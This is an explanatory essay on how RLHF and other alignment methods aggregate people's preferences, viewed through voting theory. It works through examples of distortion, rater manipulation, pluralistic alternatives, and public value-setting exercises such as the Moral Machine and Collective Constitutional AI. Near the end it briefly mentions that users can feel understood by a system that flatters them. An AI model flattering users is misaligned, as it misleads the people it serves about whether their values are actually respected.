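| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
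| *a* | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| *b* | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| *c* | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The sums are Borda scores, divided by the number of raters. Reply *b* comes first, as Belize did, although *a* is the majority winner.

If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to these win rates and set the score of *c* at 0, *a* gets 1.24 and *b* gets 1.55, so the order is the same. This is because, at the best fit, each reply's predicted win rates have the same sum as its actual ones. If the predicted win rates for *b* added up to less than 1.4, for example, raising *b*'s score slightly would make the raters' choices more probable, so the scores couldn't be the best fit. A reply with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent. If we count every reply as winning half the time against itself, the reply with the higher score must therefore have the higher sum.

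The model's predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. Here it predicts that 42 per cent of raters prefer *a* to *b*, when 60 per cent do. No scores could match all three win rates, because *a* would have to be only slightly above both *b* and *c*, while *b* was far above *c*.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation behind this argument in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

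The third step can turn a narrow lead into a wide one. In an idealised version of training, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*s* × score), where *s* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the system starts by giving the three replies equally often. With *s* = 1, it ends up giving *b* 51 per cent of the time, *a* 38 per cent and *c* 11 per cent. With *s* = 5, *b* rises to 82 per cent, *a* falls to 18 per cent and *c* falls to almost zero.

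Whether *b* deserves to win is a separate question. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies, but they also mention the usual criticism that it can favour a bland reply over a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

### How the choice of data changes the winner

The developers decide which replies raters see, and this can change which reply scores highest. Suppose they draw both replies in each pair at random, but draw some replies more often than others. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a common reply counts for more than beating a rare one. Reply *b* leads because it always beats *c*, so if *c* makes up less than a fifth of the draws, *a* gets the highest score instead.

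Developers can also choose the pairs directly. If nine comparisons in ten are between *a* and *b*, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, *a* again comes out ahead. The link with the Borda count then no longer holds. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) includes a proof that the link holds when every pair gets the same number of votes, and notes that it may fail otherwise. This matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models with the same formula but shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

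Near-copies cause a similar problem. A language model may express the same answer in many ways. If the developers add three paraphrases of *a* to the list, and raters split evenly between the four versions, each version gets a sum of 2.7 and *b* gets 2.6. The paraphrases make *a* the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to replies that resemble many others. This works if we can measure how similar two replies are, but somebody has to choose the measure.

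Some developers simplify the data before fitting the scores by replacing all the votes on a pair with the majority's choice. In the example, *a* then wins both of its contests, *b* wins one and *c* wins none, so *a* comes first. This simplification changes the voting rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of pairwise majority votes they win.

The result also depends on who the raters are. If 70 per cent of them, instead of 60, ranked the replies *a*, *b*, *c*, then *a* would beat *b* by 1.4 to 1.3. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) observes that developers often recruit whoever is easiest to find, which can give some groups too much weight. It proposes using panels that match the population's demographics, an idea borrowed from citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. Such panels would give a fairer sample of opinions, but we would still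 need to decide how to combine them.

### Which axioms the method violates

When the list of replies is fixed and each reply has its own score, the method follows unanimous preferences but, like the Borda count, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the developers remove *c* from the list, *a* wins, just as Acapulco won once Cape Cod was removed.

The method also violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the scores to reproduce the majority ranking whenever the majority votes between pairs form a consistent ranking. Here the majority ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, but the scores put *b* first.

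In practice, reward models must score replies that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the reply rather than giving each reply a separate score. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that the fitted scores can then violate even the Pareto condition, so that of two replies, the one everyone prefers gets the lower score.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example that shows how a related failure can happen with just one rater. We can fill it in as follows. Suppose we describe replies by how thorough and how polite they are, and the rater cares twice as much about politeness:

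| | Thoroughness | Politeness | Rater's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *z* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reward model scores each reply with a weighted sum of its two features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The rater prefers *x* to both other replies and *z* to *y*. Since *x* stands out for its thoroughness, a large weight on thoroughness lets the model assign high probability to the rater's choice in two of the three comparisons. The model gets the third wrong, but the difference between *y* and *z* is so small that the error adds little to the training loss. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on thoroughness and ranks *y* above *z*, although the only rater prefers *z*.

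This example needs a limit on the size of the weights. With several raters, disagreement can also limit the weights, because large weights lead to confident predictions that some raters will contradict.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer and suitable limits on its weights. They think these failures matter most when a few written principles replace the raters, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. A large group of raters will rarely be unanimous, but two or three principles will often favor the same reply. If the condition fails in such a case, a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score.

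Hollender and Kraiczy show that better data can restore the Pareto condition when scores are weighted sums of features. Their result applies to an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Even then, majority consistency can fail. These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur in the much larger reward models that companies use.

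### How much welfare the method can lose

Comparisons don't show how strongly raters feel. Suppose the 60 per cent value *a* at 1, *b* at 0.9 and *c* at 0, while the 40 per cent value *b* at 1, *c* at 0.5 and *a* at 0. Average welfare is 0.94 with *b* and 0.6 with *a*. But if the 60 per cent value *b* at only 0.1, the average with *b* falls to 0.46, and *a* is better. The raters make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model ranks *b* first in both.

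*Distortion* measures how bad this problem can get. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average welfare they could have had. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate it for several training methods. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utility function *u*, choosing *x* over *y* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))). The number *β* measures how consistently people choose what they prefer.

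The model assumes that all raters have the same *β* and make more mistakes when they care less, so their inconsistency is evidence of how much they care. If *β* is very large, raters nearly always choose what they prefer, and this evidence disappears. But if two people care equally and one is more decisive, the model treats the decisive one as caring more.

If each rater compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

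(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

If people choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, *β* is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

The following case comes close to that limit. About 19 per cent of raters get 1 unit of utility from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 81 per cent get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority chooses the special reply almost every time, while the majority leans only slightly against it, so the special reply wins half its comparisons. Each rater values the other replies equally, so comparisons between them also split evenly. A developer who sees only these results can't tell which reply is special, although its average utility is 0.19 and each of the others averages 0.08.

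RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that without the penalty for drifting, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 in our example, and at least roughly *β* for large *β*. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with *β* if raters mostly compare replies with an excellent reply that the system almost never writes. The scores then depend on how often each reply beats the excellent one, and a reply that a tiny minority loves may beat it slightly more often than a reply that most people find tolerable. Since the penalty keeps the system from switching to the excellent reply, the system learns to write the one that hardly anybody likes. If developers' choices of the two replies in a pair are also correlated, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed *β*.

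Collecting more data from each rater can reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

### What raters can gain by misreporting

Because the scores follow the Borda count, the raters who want *a* can manipulate them in the same way as the friends who wanted Acapulco could, by falsely ranking *b* last. If a quarter of all raters do this, *a* overtakes *b*.

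A single rater who misreports their preferences can sometimes make the trained system almost as bad as possible for the group. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case for methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. One rater strongly disagrees with everyone else, and gains this much influence by pretending to have an extreme preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

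Ensuring that raters can't gain by lying can also lower welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best average welfare, where *k* is the number of raters. The method might have to follow one rater's preferences even when all the others oppose them, or choose between two options that are nearly worthless to everyone.

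Their own proposal takes the median of the raters' estimated weights for each feature, together with a cautious estimate of welfare. As with the club's budget, exaggerating doesn't move the median any further. Raters still have some incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each rater compares more pairs. As the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, the system approaches the best average welfare. The result assumes that developers can adjust each feature of the system's behaviour without affecting the others, which is doubtful if, for example, more cautious replies tend to be less helpful.

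*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds other strategy-proof methods by setting aside the problem of estimating preferences. One is random dictatorship. Another is to hold a separate vote on each pair of actions the system will have to choose between. People gain nothing by exaggerating in these votes, because only the direction of their preference counts.

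### Other rules on the same example

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes finding one reply that most people can accept from representing the range of what people want, two aims that developers may confuse. The alternatives to standard RLHF differ partly because they have different aims.

MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model for each group of raters and trains the system to raise the lowest group's average. To apply it here, suppose each group gets 2 units of welfare from its first choice, 1 from its second and 0 from its third. Always giving *b* leaves the majority with 1 unit. Giving *a* one-third of the time and *b* two-thirds of the time is better, since both groups then average 4/3. The result would be the same if the groups made up 99 and 1 per cent of raters, because the method ignores group size. It also needs welfare levels that can be compared between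 groups. Bradley–Terry scores can't provide these, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change the preferences they predict. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate this method too.

*Nash learning* looks for a way of choosing replies, possibly at random and without scoring them, that no other way would beat in a vote. If we draw one reply this way and another in any rival way, a rater picked at random is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. Social choice theorists call this a *maximal lottery*. When there is a majority winner, the lottery always chooses it, so here the system would always give *a*. If the raters had the three friends' circular preferences, it would give each reply a third of the time.

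Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater, which is about 2.34 in the earlier example. Gölz and colleagues prove that this holds with or without the penalty and however developers choose the pairs. But a good worst-case guarantee for average welfare doesn't protect minorities. In our example, 40 per cent of people would always get the reply they like least.

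*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes proportional representation, in which the system's behaviour reflects how common each opinion is. In our example, the system would give *a* 60 per cent of the time and *b* 40 per cent. The method estimates these shares from pairwise comparisons alone. Here the comparisons give the exact shares, because everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so anyone who prefers *a* to *b* must put *a* first. Often they give only a range. If raters split evenly on all three pairs, *a* could be the favourite of anywhere between none and half of them. The method can also shift gradually towards always choosing the majority winner, which makes it less proportional.

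Developers could keep several reward models, such as one for people who rank the replies *a*, *b*, *c* and another for those who rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The system could then show both *a* and *b*, choose between the models at random, or use the one that fits the person asking.

| Method | What the system gives |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with a very weak penalty | Always *b* |
| RLHF on majority labels with a very weak penalty | Always *a* |
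| Protecting the worst-off group | *a* one-third of the time, *b* two-thirds |
| Nash learning | Always *a* |
| Proportional representation | *a* 60% of the time, *b* 40% |
| A reward model for each group, matched to the user | *a* to the majority, *b* to the minority |

Matching replies to users gives everyone their first choice, but it is harder when groups overlap. Someone may belong to one group by age and another by profession, but can get only one reply. Ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, too many to train a separate system for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns one system for all the groups, using one comparison per person. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The number of people needed grows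 as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks.

Halpern and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93 per cent of the welfare that the best single lottery could have given it, instead of 78 per cent. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing what to write, and each person can have a different coffee. A system that decides who gets a kidney can't give each person the outcome they prefer. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised replies may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

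Most of these alternatives are still research proposals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says they make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of the work connecting them to social choice has appeared only in preprints and isn't settled practice.

### Do the classical theorems still apply?

Arrow imagined people ranking a fixed list of options. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and nobody could rank even the ones that make sense. Developers have only a sparse set of comparisons, so, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a reward model has to generalise from the replies raters saw to new replies, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the raters to everyone else. The trained system's behaviour is what ultimately matters, and it can violate an axiom that the reward model satisfies.

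An and Du argue that classical results can mislead. A worst-case theorem may rule out a method that works well on realistic data, and a method with a proven guarantee may fail when people adapt to it or the data change. They describe a growing body of work in which researchers instead train aggregation rules on data and use the axioms as design constraints and tests. But a rule that passes every test may still violate an axiom in an untested case.

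The mismatch weakens the theorems' positive results more than their negative ones. The Borda count always follows unanimous preferences, but a reward model that has to generalise may not. But some prompts have only a few sensible replies, such as yes, no and a refusal to answer. A method that can go wrong with three options can also go wrong on these prompts, though we would need data to say how often.

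Developers may also be able to make the number of outputs manageable. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as how honest or how cautious an action is. They can then summarise a system's behaviour as a short list of numbers, which records how far its choices move each feature across all the situations it will face. To find a person's welfare, we multiply each number by that person's weight for the feature and add the results. Developers can then choose a system by choosing among these lists, maximising total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up utilities.

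This approach depends on having the right features. If someone cares about honesty only when the stakes are high, separate features for honesty and stakes can't represent that preference. The developers would have to add a feature for the combination.

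## What happened when people were asked to choose an automated system's values?

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that developers can't avoid moral choices by asking society what a system should do. Society has no single view until someone has made three decisions:

- *Standing*: whose views count?
- *Measurement*: how do we find out what those views are?
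- *Aggregation*: how do we combine them into one view that guides the system?

A voting rule only aggregates preferences. Baum adds that designers can't leave these decisions to the system, because it can't consult anyone until they specify whom to consult. Designers must decide, for example, whether future generations count, and whether the system itself does.

### Who should a driverless car save?

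The best-known attempt began in 2016, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine. Each visitor saw 13 accidents in which a driverless car had to kill one of two groups, and chose which group would die. The groups differed in things such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed almost 40 million of these choices, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018).

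The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors also tended to save people of high status, such as executives, over homeless people.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used these data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). People can't vote on what a car should do in the moments before a crash, so the system predicts how they would vote.

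1. *Collect comparisons.* They used answers from 1.3 million people.
2. *Model each person.* They fitted a weight for each feature of an accident, such as the number of children in danger, so that the weights predicted that person's choices.
3. *Average the weights.* This gave one model for the whole population.
4. *Vote on each new case.* The system uses the averaged model to predict everyone's rankings of the options, then applies a voting rule.

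The choice of voting rule matters very little. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if the averaged model scores *x* above *y*, any ranking with *x* above *y* has at least as many predicted supporters as the same ranking with *x* and *y* swapped. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and many others therefore all choose the option with the highest score, but only because the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements.

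Averaging also gives minorities less than their share. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton consider a population of two groups, each with uniform views. They show that the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

We can see this by drawing each group's weights for two features as an arrow. Suppose the arrows are equally long, a quarter of people belong to the minority, and cases differ in every direction equally often. If each group cares about a different feature, the arrows are at right angles and the minority wins about 20 per cent of disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins about 9 per cent. Feffer and colleagues also show that when both groups report strategically, the majority wins every disputed case in any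 stable outcome where neither group randomises its reports.

Noothigattu and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept, not as something to install in cars.

### Who should get donated food?

A Pittsburgh charity called 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide where each donation goes. Delivering to a nearby organisation takes the volunteer less time, but one further away may serve a poorer area.

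*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes how they designed an algorithm for this decision with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty, size and how recently they had received food. The researchers fitted a model to each participant's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they chose whether the model or the rule should represent them.

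For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. When asked how much say each group should have, participants on average gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Standing therefore involved deciding both who should take part and how much each group's views should count.

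When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it would have sent more food to organisations in poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making the trips longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. The results are encouraging, but the setting was unusually favourable because the participants knew the work, shared a broad aim and were choosing among a few measurable features.

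The algorithm was designed to give staff a ranked list of recommendations, so a person still made the final choice.

### A public constitution for a language model

A language model answers questions about almost anything, so its developers can't list a few features in advance. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a *constitution*, a set of written principles that an AI system uses to judge replies. In 2023 the company worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to see what would happen if members of the public wrote the principles. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues report the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

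The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically impossible to follow.

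The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To choose principles, the researchers looked for statements with support in both groups, using a score that roughly multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group contains 80 per cent of participants and the other 20 per cent:

| | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | Score |
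|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Second statement | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second has the higher score. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted, provided the software identifies it as a separate group. If the software had put everyone in one group, the first statement would have won. The method also leaves out contested questions. Participants disagreed about whether an AI system should put the common good above individual liberty, so the constitution included neither position.

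About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the system should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the standard model refused to answer. The two models expressed similar political views.

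Public input didn't make the model worse and may have made it less biased. But we can't be sure that the public's values explain the difference. The researchers had to merge similar statements and rewrite them as instructions for comparing replies, so some of the effect could come from the researchers' wording.

Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone still has to decide what happens when the principles conflict. If participants endorse both honesty and kindness, the votes don't show which should prevail when a user asks for an opinion of a bad poem. Edelman and colleagues add that written principles leave a great deal to the model's interpretation. An AI moderator with a rule against slurs, for example, might ban members of a minority for using one they are reclaiming.

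### Did the results bind anyone?

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect reasons as well as votes in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), a project that OpenAI funded. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot then summarised each person's values, meaning what they thought ChatGPT should pay attention to when answering. Participants judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser.

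The researchers combined the judgements into a network and looked for the values at the top. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone labelling those people experts. This is a more promising way to use expertise than deciding in advance whose votes count for more. But people who were satisfied with a trial might react differently if the result governed a system they used every day.

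In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective Alignment*, an exercise in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible replies to sensitive questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changes and adopted only some of them.

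None of these exercises was binding on the organisation that ran the system. Anthropic later chose to add one principle from the public experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The company's own staff wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026.

A developer can have good reasons to keep the final say. A thousand people answering an online survey may overlook a serious danger, and they aren't responsible for the consequences. But if the developer can ignore any result it dislikes, the exercise is a consultation rather than a vote, and even an excellent aggregation rule gives the participants very little power.

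### Do people give the same answer twice?

Most of these methods measure each person's views only once. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues tested whether one measurement is enough. In ten sessions over two weeks, they asked the same people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, changing only the order of presentation. On controversial questions, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and some people changed much more than others. Changes were more common when people found a question hard or took longer to answer it.

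This doesn't necessarily undermine a large vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people would settle on *x* and 40 per cent on *y*, but everyone departs from their settled view 15 per cent of the time. On a given day, *x* would get 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57 per cent of the votes. Its lead is smaller, but it still wins if there are enough voters.

The result can change if one side's answers are less stable than the other's. Suppose 52 per cent of people would settle on *x* but answer differently 15 per cent of the time, while the other 48 per cent depart from their view only 5 per cent of the time. Then *x* gets 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 46.6 per cent, and loses. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the errors don't cancel out.

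Instability matters even more when a model votes on someone's behalf. If a volunteer at the food charity was tired on the day she compared recipients, her model would apply that day's answers to every later donation. Asking people again on another day would reduce this problem, though it would take more time.

These figures are also relevant to reward models, which usually treat disagreement between raters as noise. If everyone had the same settled view but voted against it 15 per cent of the time, votes would split about 85 to 15. A split of 60 to 40 would therefore need another explanation, most obviously that people really disagree.

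We also shouldn't assume that a person's first answer is her true one. If she changes her mind about a hard case, she may have thought about it more carefully. A voting system that collects her answer only once can't show whether she would change it after more thought or only because her mood had changed.

### Prejudice, samples and agendas

The Moral Machine shows why people worry about letting a majority choose. Its visitors favoured executives over homeless people, and a self-driving car that followed their preferences would treat homeless people as less worth saving, which would be unacceptable however many people took part.

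One reply is to limit what the vote can decide. A German government commission concluded in 2017 that when an accident is unavoidable, a car must not choose between people by personal features such as age or sex. Germany put a similar ban into law in 2021. The law rules out one of the strongest preferences in the survey. As in Nozick's account of rights, public preferences can guide only the choices that the limits leave open.

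Rachel Freedman and colleagues also give public opinion a limited role in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The algorithm arranges as many transplants as possible, and uses the public's views about patients' age, health and drinking only to choose between plans with the same number of transplants. Prejudice in those views can't reduce the number of transplants, but it could still mean that an older patient is passed over every time plans are tied.

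Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a different kind of limit on harm, one that depends on people's own preferences. They measure each person's welfare against what that person could expect if the system picked between options at random. A limit of zero harm would ensure that nobody expects to do worse than that. They also consider limits that let someone lose more when the public gains more. They illustrate the effects with people's actual preferences about kidneys, donated food, chatbot replies and accidents.

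These limits protect minorities whose preferences the developer has collected, but not people without standing. They also count someone who wants a system to discriminate as harmed when it refuses, so developers would still need to decide which preferences to filter out.

Proportional rules don't solve this problem either. They give each group some of what it wants, which is attractive when people reasonably want different things from a chatbot. But if 30 per cent of people want a car to sacrifice the homeless, that doesn't mean the car should do so 30 per cent of the time.

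Another objection concerns the sample. Most Moral Machine visitors who gave details about themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, collected ratings of language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found that the models' rankings depended on who was in the sample. Choosing participants by lot can correct for who volunteers, but someone must first define the population. The participants in Anthropic's experiment resembled the American public quite closely, but many of Claude's users live outside the United States.

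The organiser also decides what to ask. The Moral Machine made visitors choose who would die and gave them no way to say that a feature shouldn't matter. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating people equally, and most people chose it for features such as gender and social status. The apparently widespread prejudice in the Moral Machine's results was therefore at least partly due to how it posed the question.

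Letting participants write statements, as Anthropic did, makes the agenda more open, although the organisers still moderate it. Deliberation can help too, because people who discuss a question can object to its framing. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss in small groups, with access to experts, how chatbots should behave. Such discussions give better evidence of people's considered views than a quick survey, but the organisers still choose the experts and the briefing materials.

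### Measuring whether a system matches people's values

After people choose a set of values, we still need a way to tell whether a system follows them. Peterson and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argue in *How to Measure Value Alignment in AI* (2024) that without a measure of alignment, we can't say whether one system is better aligned than another. Peterson returned to the subject in a 2025 article, *Aligning Technology with Human Values*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "the measurement problem".

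Their proposal represents values and norms as regions in a space of cases. People compare the cases, and we place those that seem morally alike close together. Each principle has typical cases, and a new case falls under the principle whose typical cases it most resembles. We can then compare how people and an AI system divide up the space. The method doesn't require us to write down a utility function for human values.

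For example, suppose cases lie on a single scale, with a typical case for protecting someone's privacy at 0 and a typical case for disclosing information to prevent harm at 10. People then draw the line halfway, at 5. If an AI system puts the typical case for disclosure at 8, it draws the line at 4, so it disagrees with people about cases between 4 and 5. If cases are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that is one case in ten. If most of the cases the system handles are between 4 and 5, it will usually be wrong.

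The number also depends on whose line we use. Suppose half of people draw it at 3 and the other half at 7. A system that draws it at 5 matches the average but disagrees with everyone on 20 per cent of cases. A system that draws it at 3 agrees completely with half of people and disagrees with the other half on 40 per cent of cases, so the average disagreement is also 20 per cent. Choosing between them means deciding whether it is better to disappoint everyone a little or half of people a lot, which is a question about aggregation that more precise measurement can't settle.

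*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. It also describes researchers replacing human judges with AI systems and synthetic data. That may be an inexpensive way to predict what people would say, but it doesn't measure anyone's actual views.

Another approach is to ask users directly. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire, tested with 607 users, that measures whether people think a system understands their values and acts on them. This helps show how a system seems to its users, but someone can feel understood by a system that flatters them.

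Neither approach requires the system to have any moral understanding. According to Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), Peterson thinks AI can mimic human decisions but can't truly make moral choices, although people can align it with values such as fairness and safety. On this view, a high alignment score measures how well a tool fits certain people's values, not whether those values are good or whether the right people chose them.
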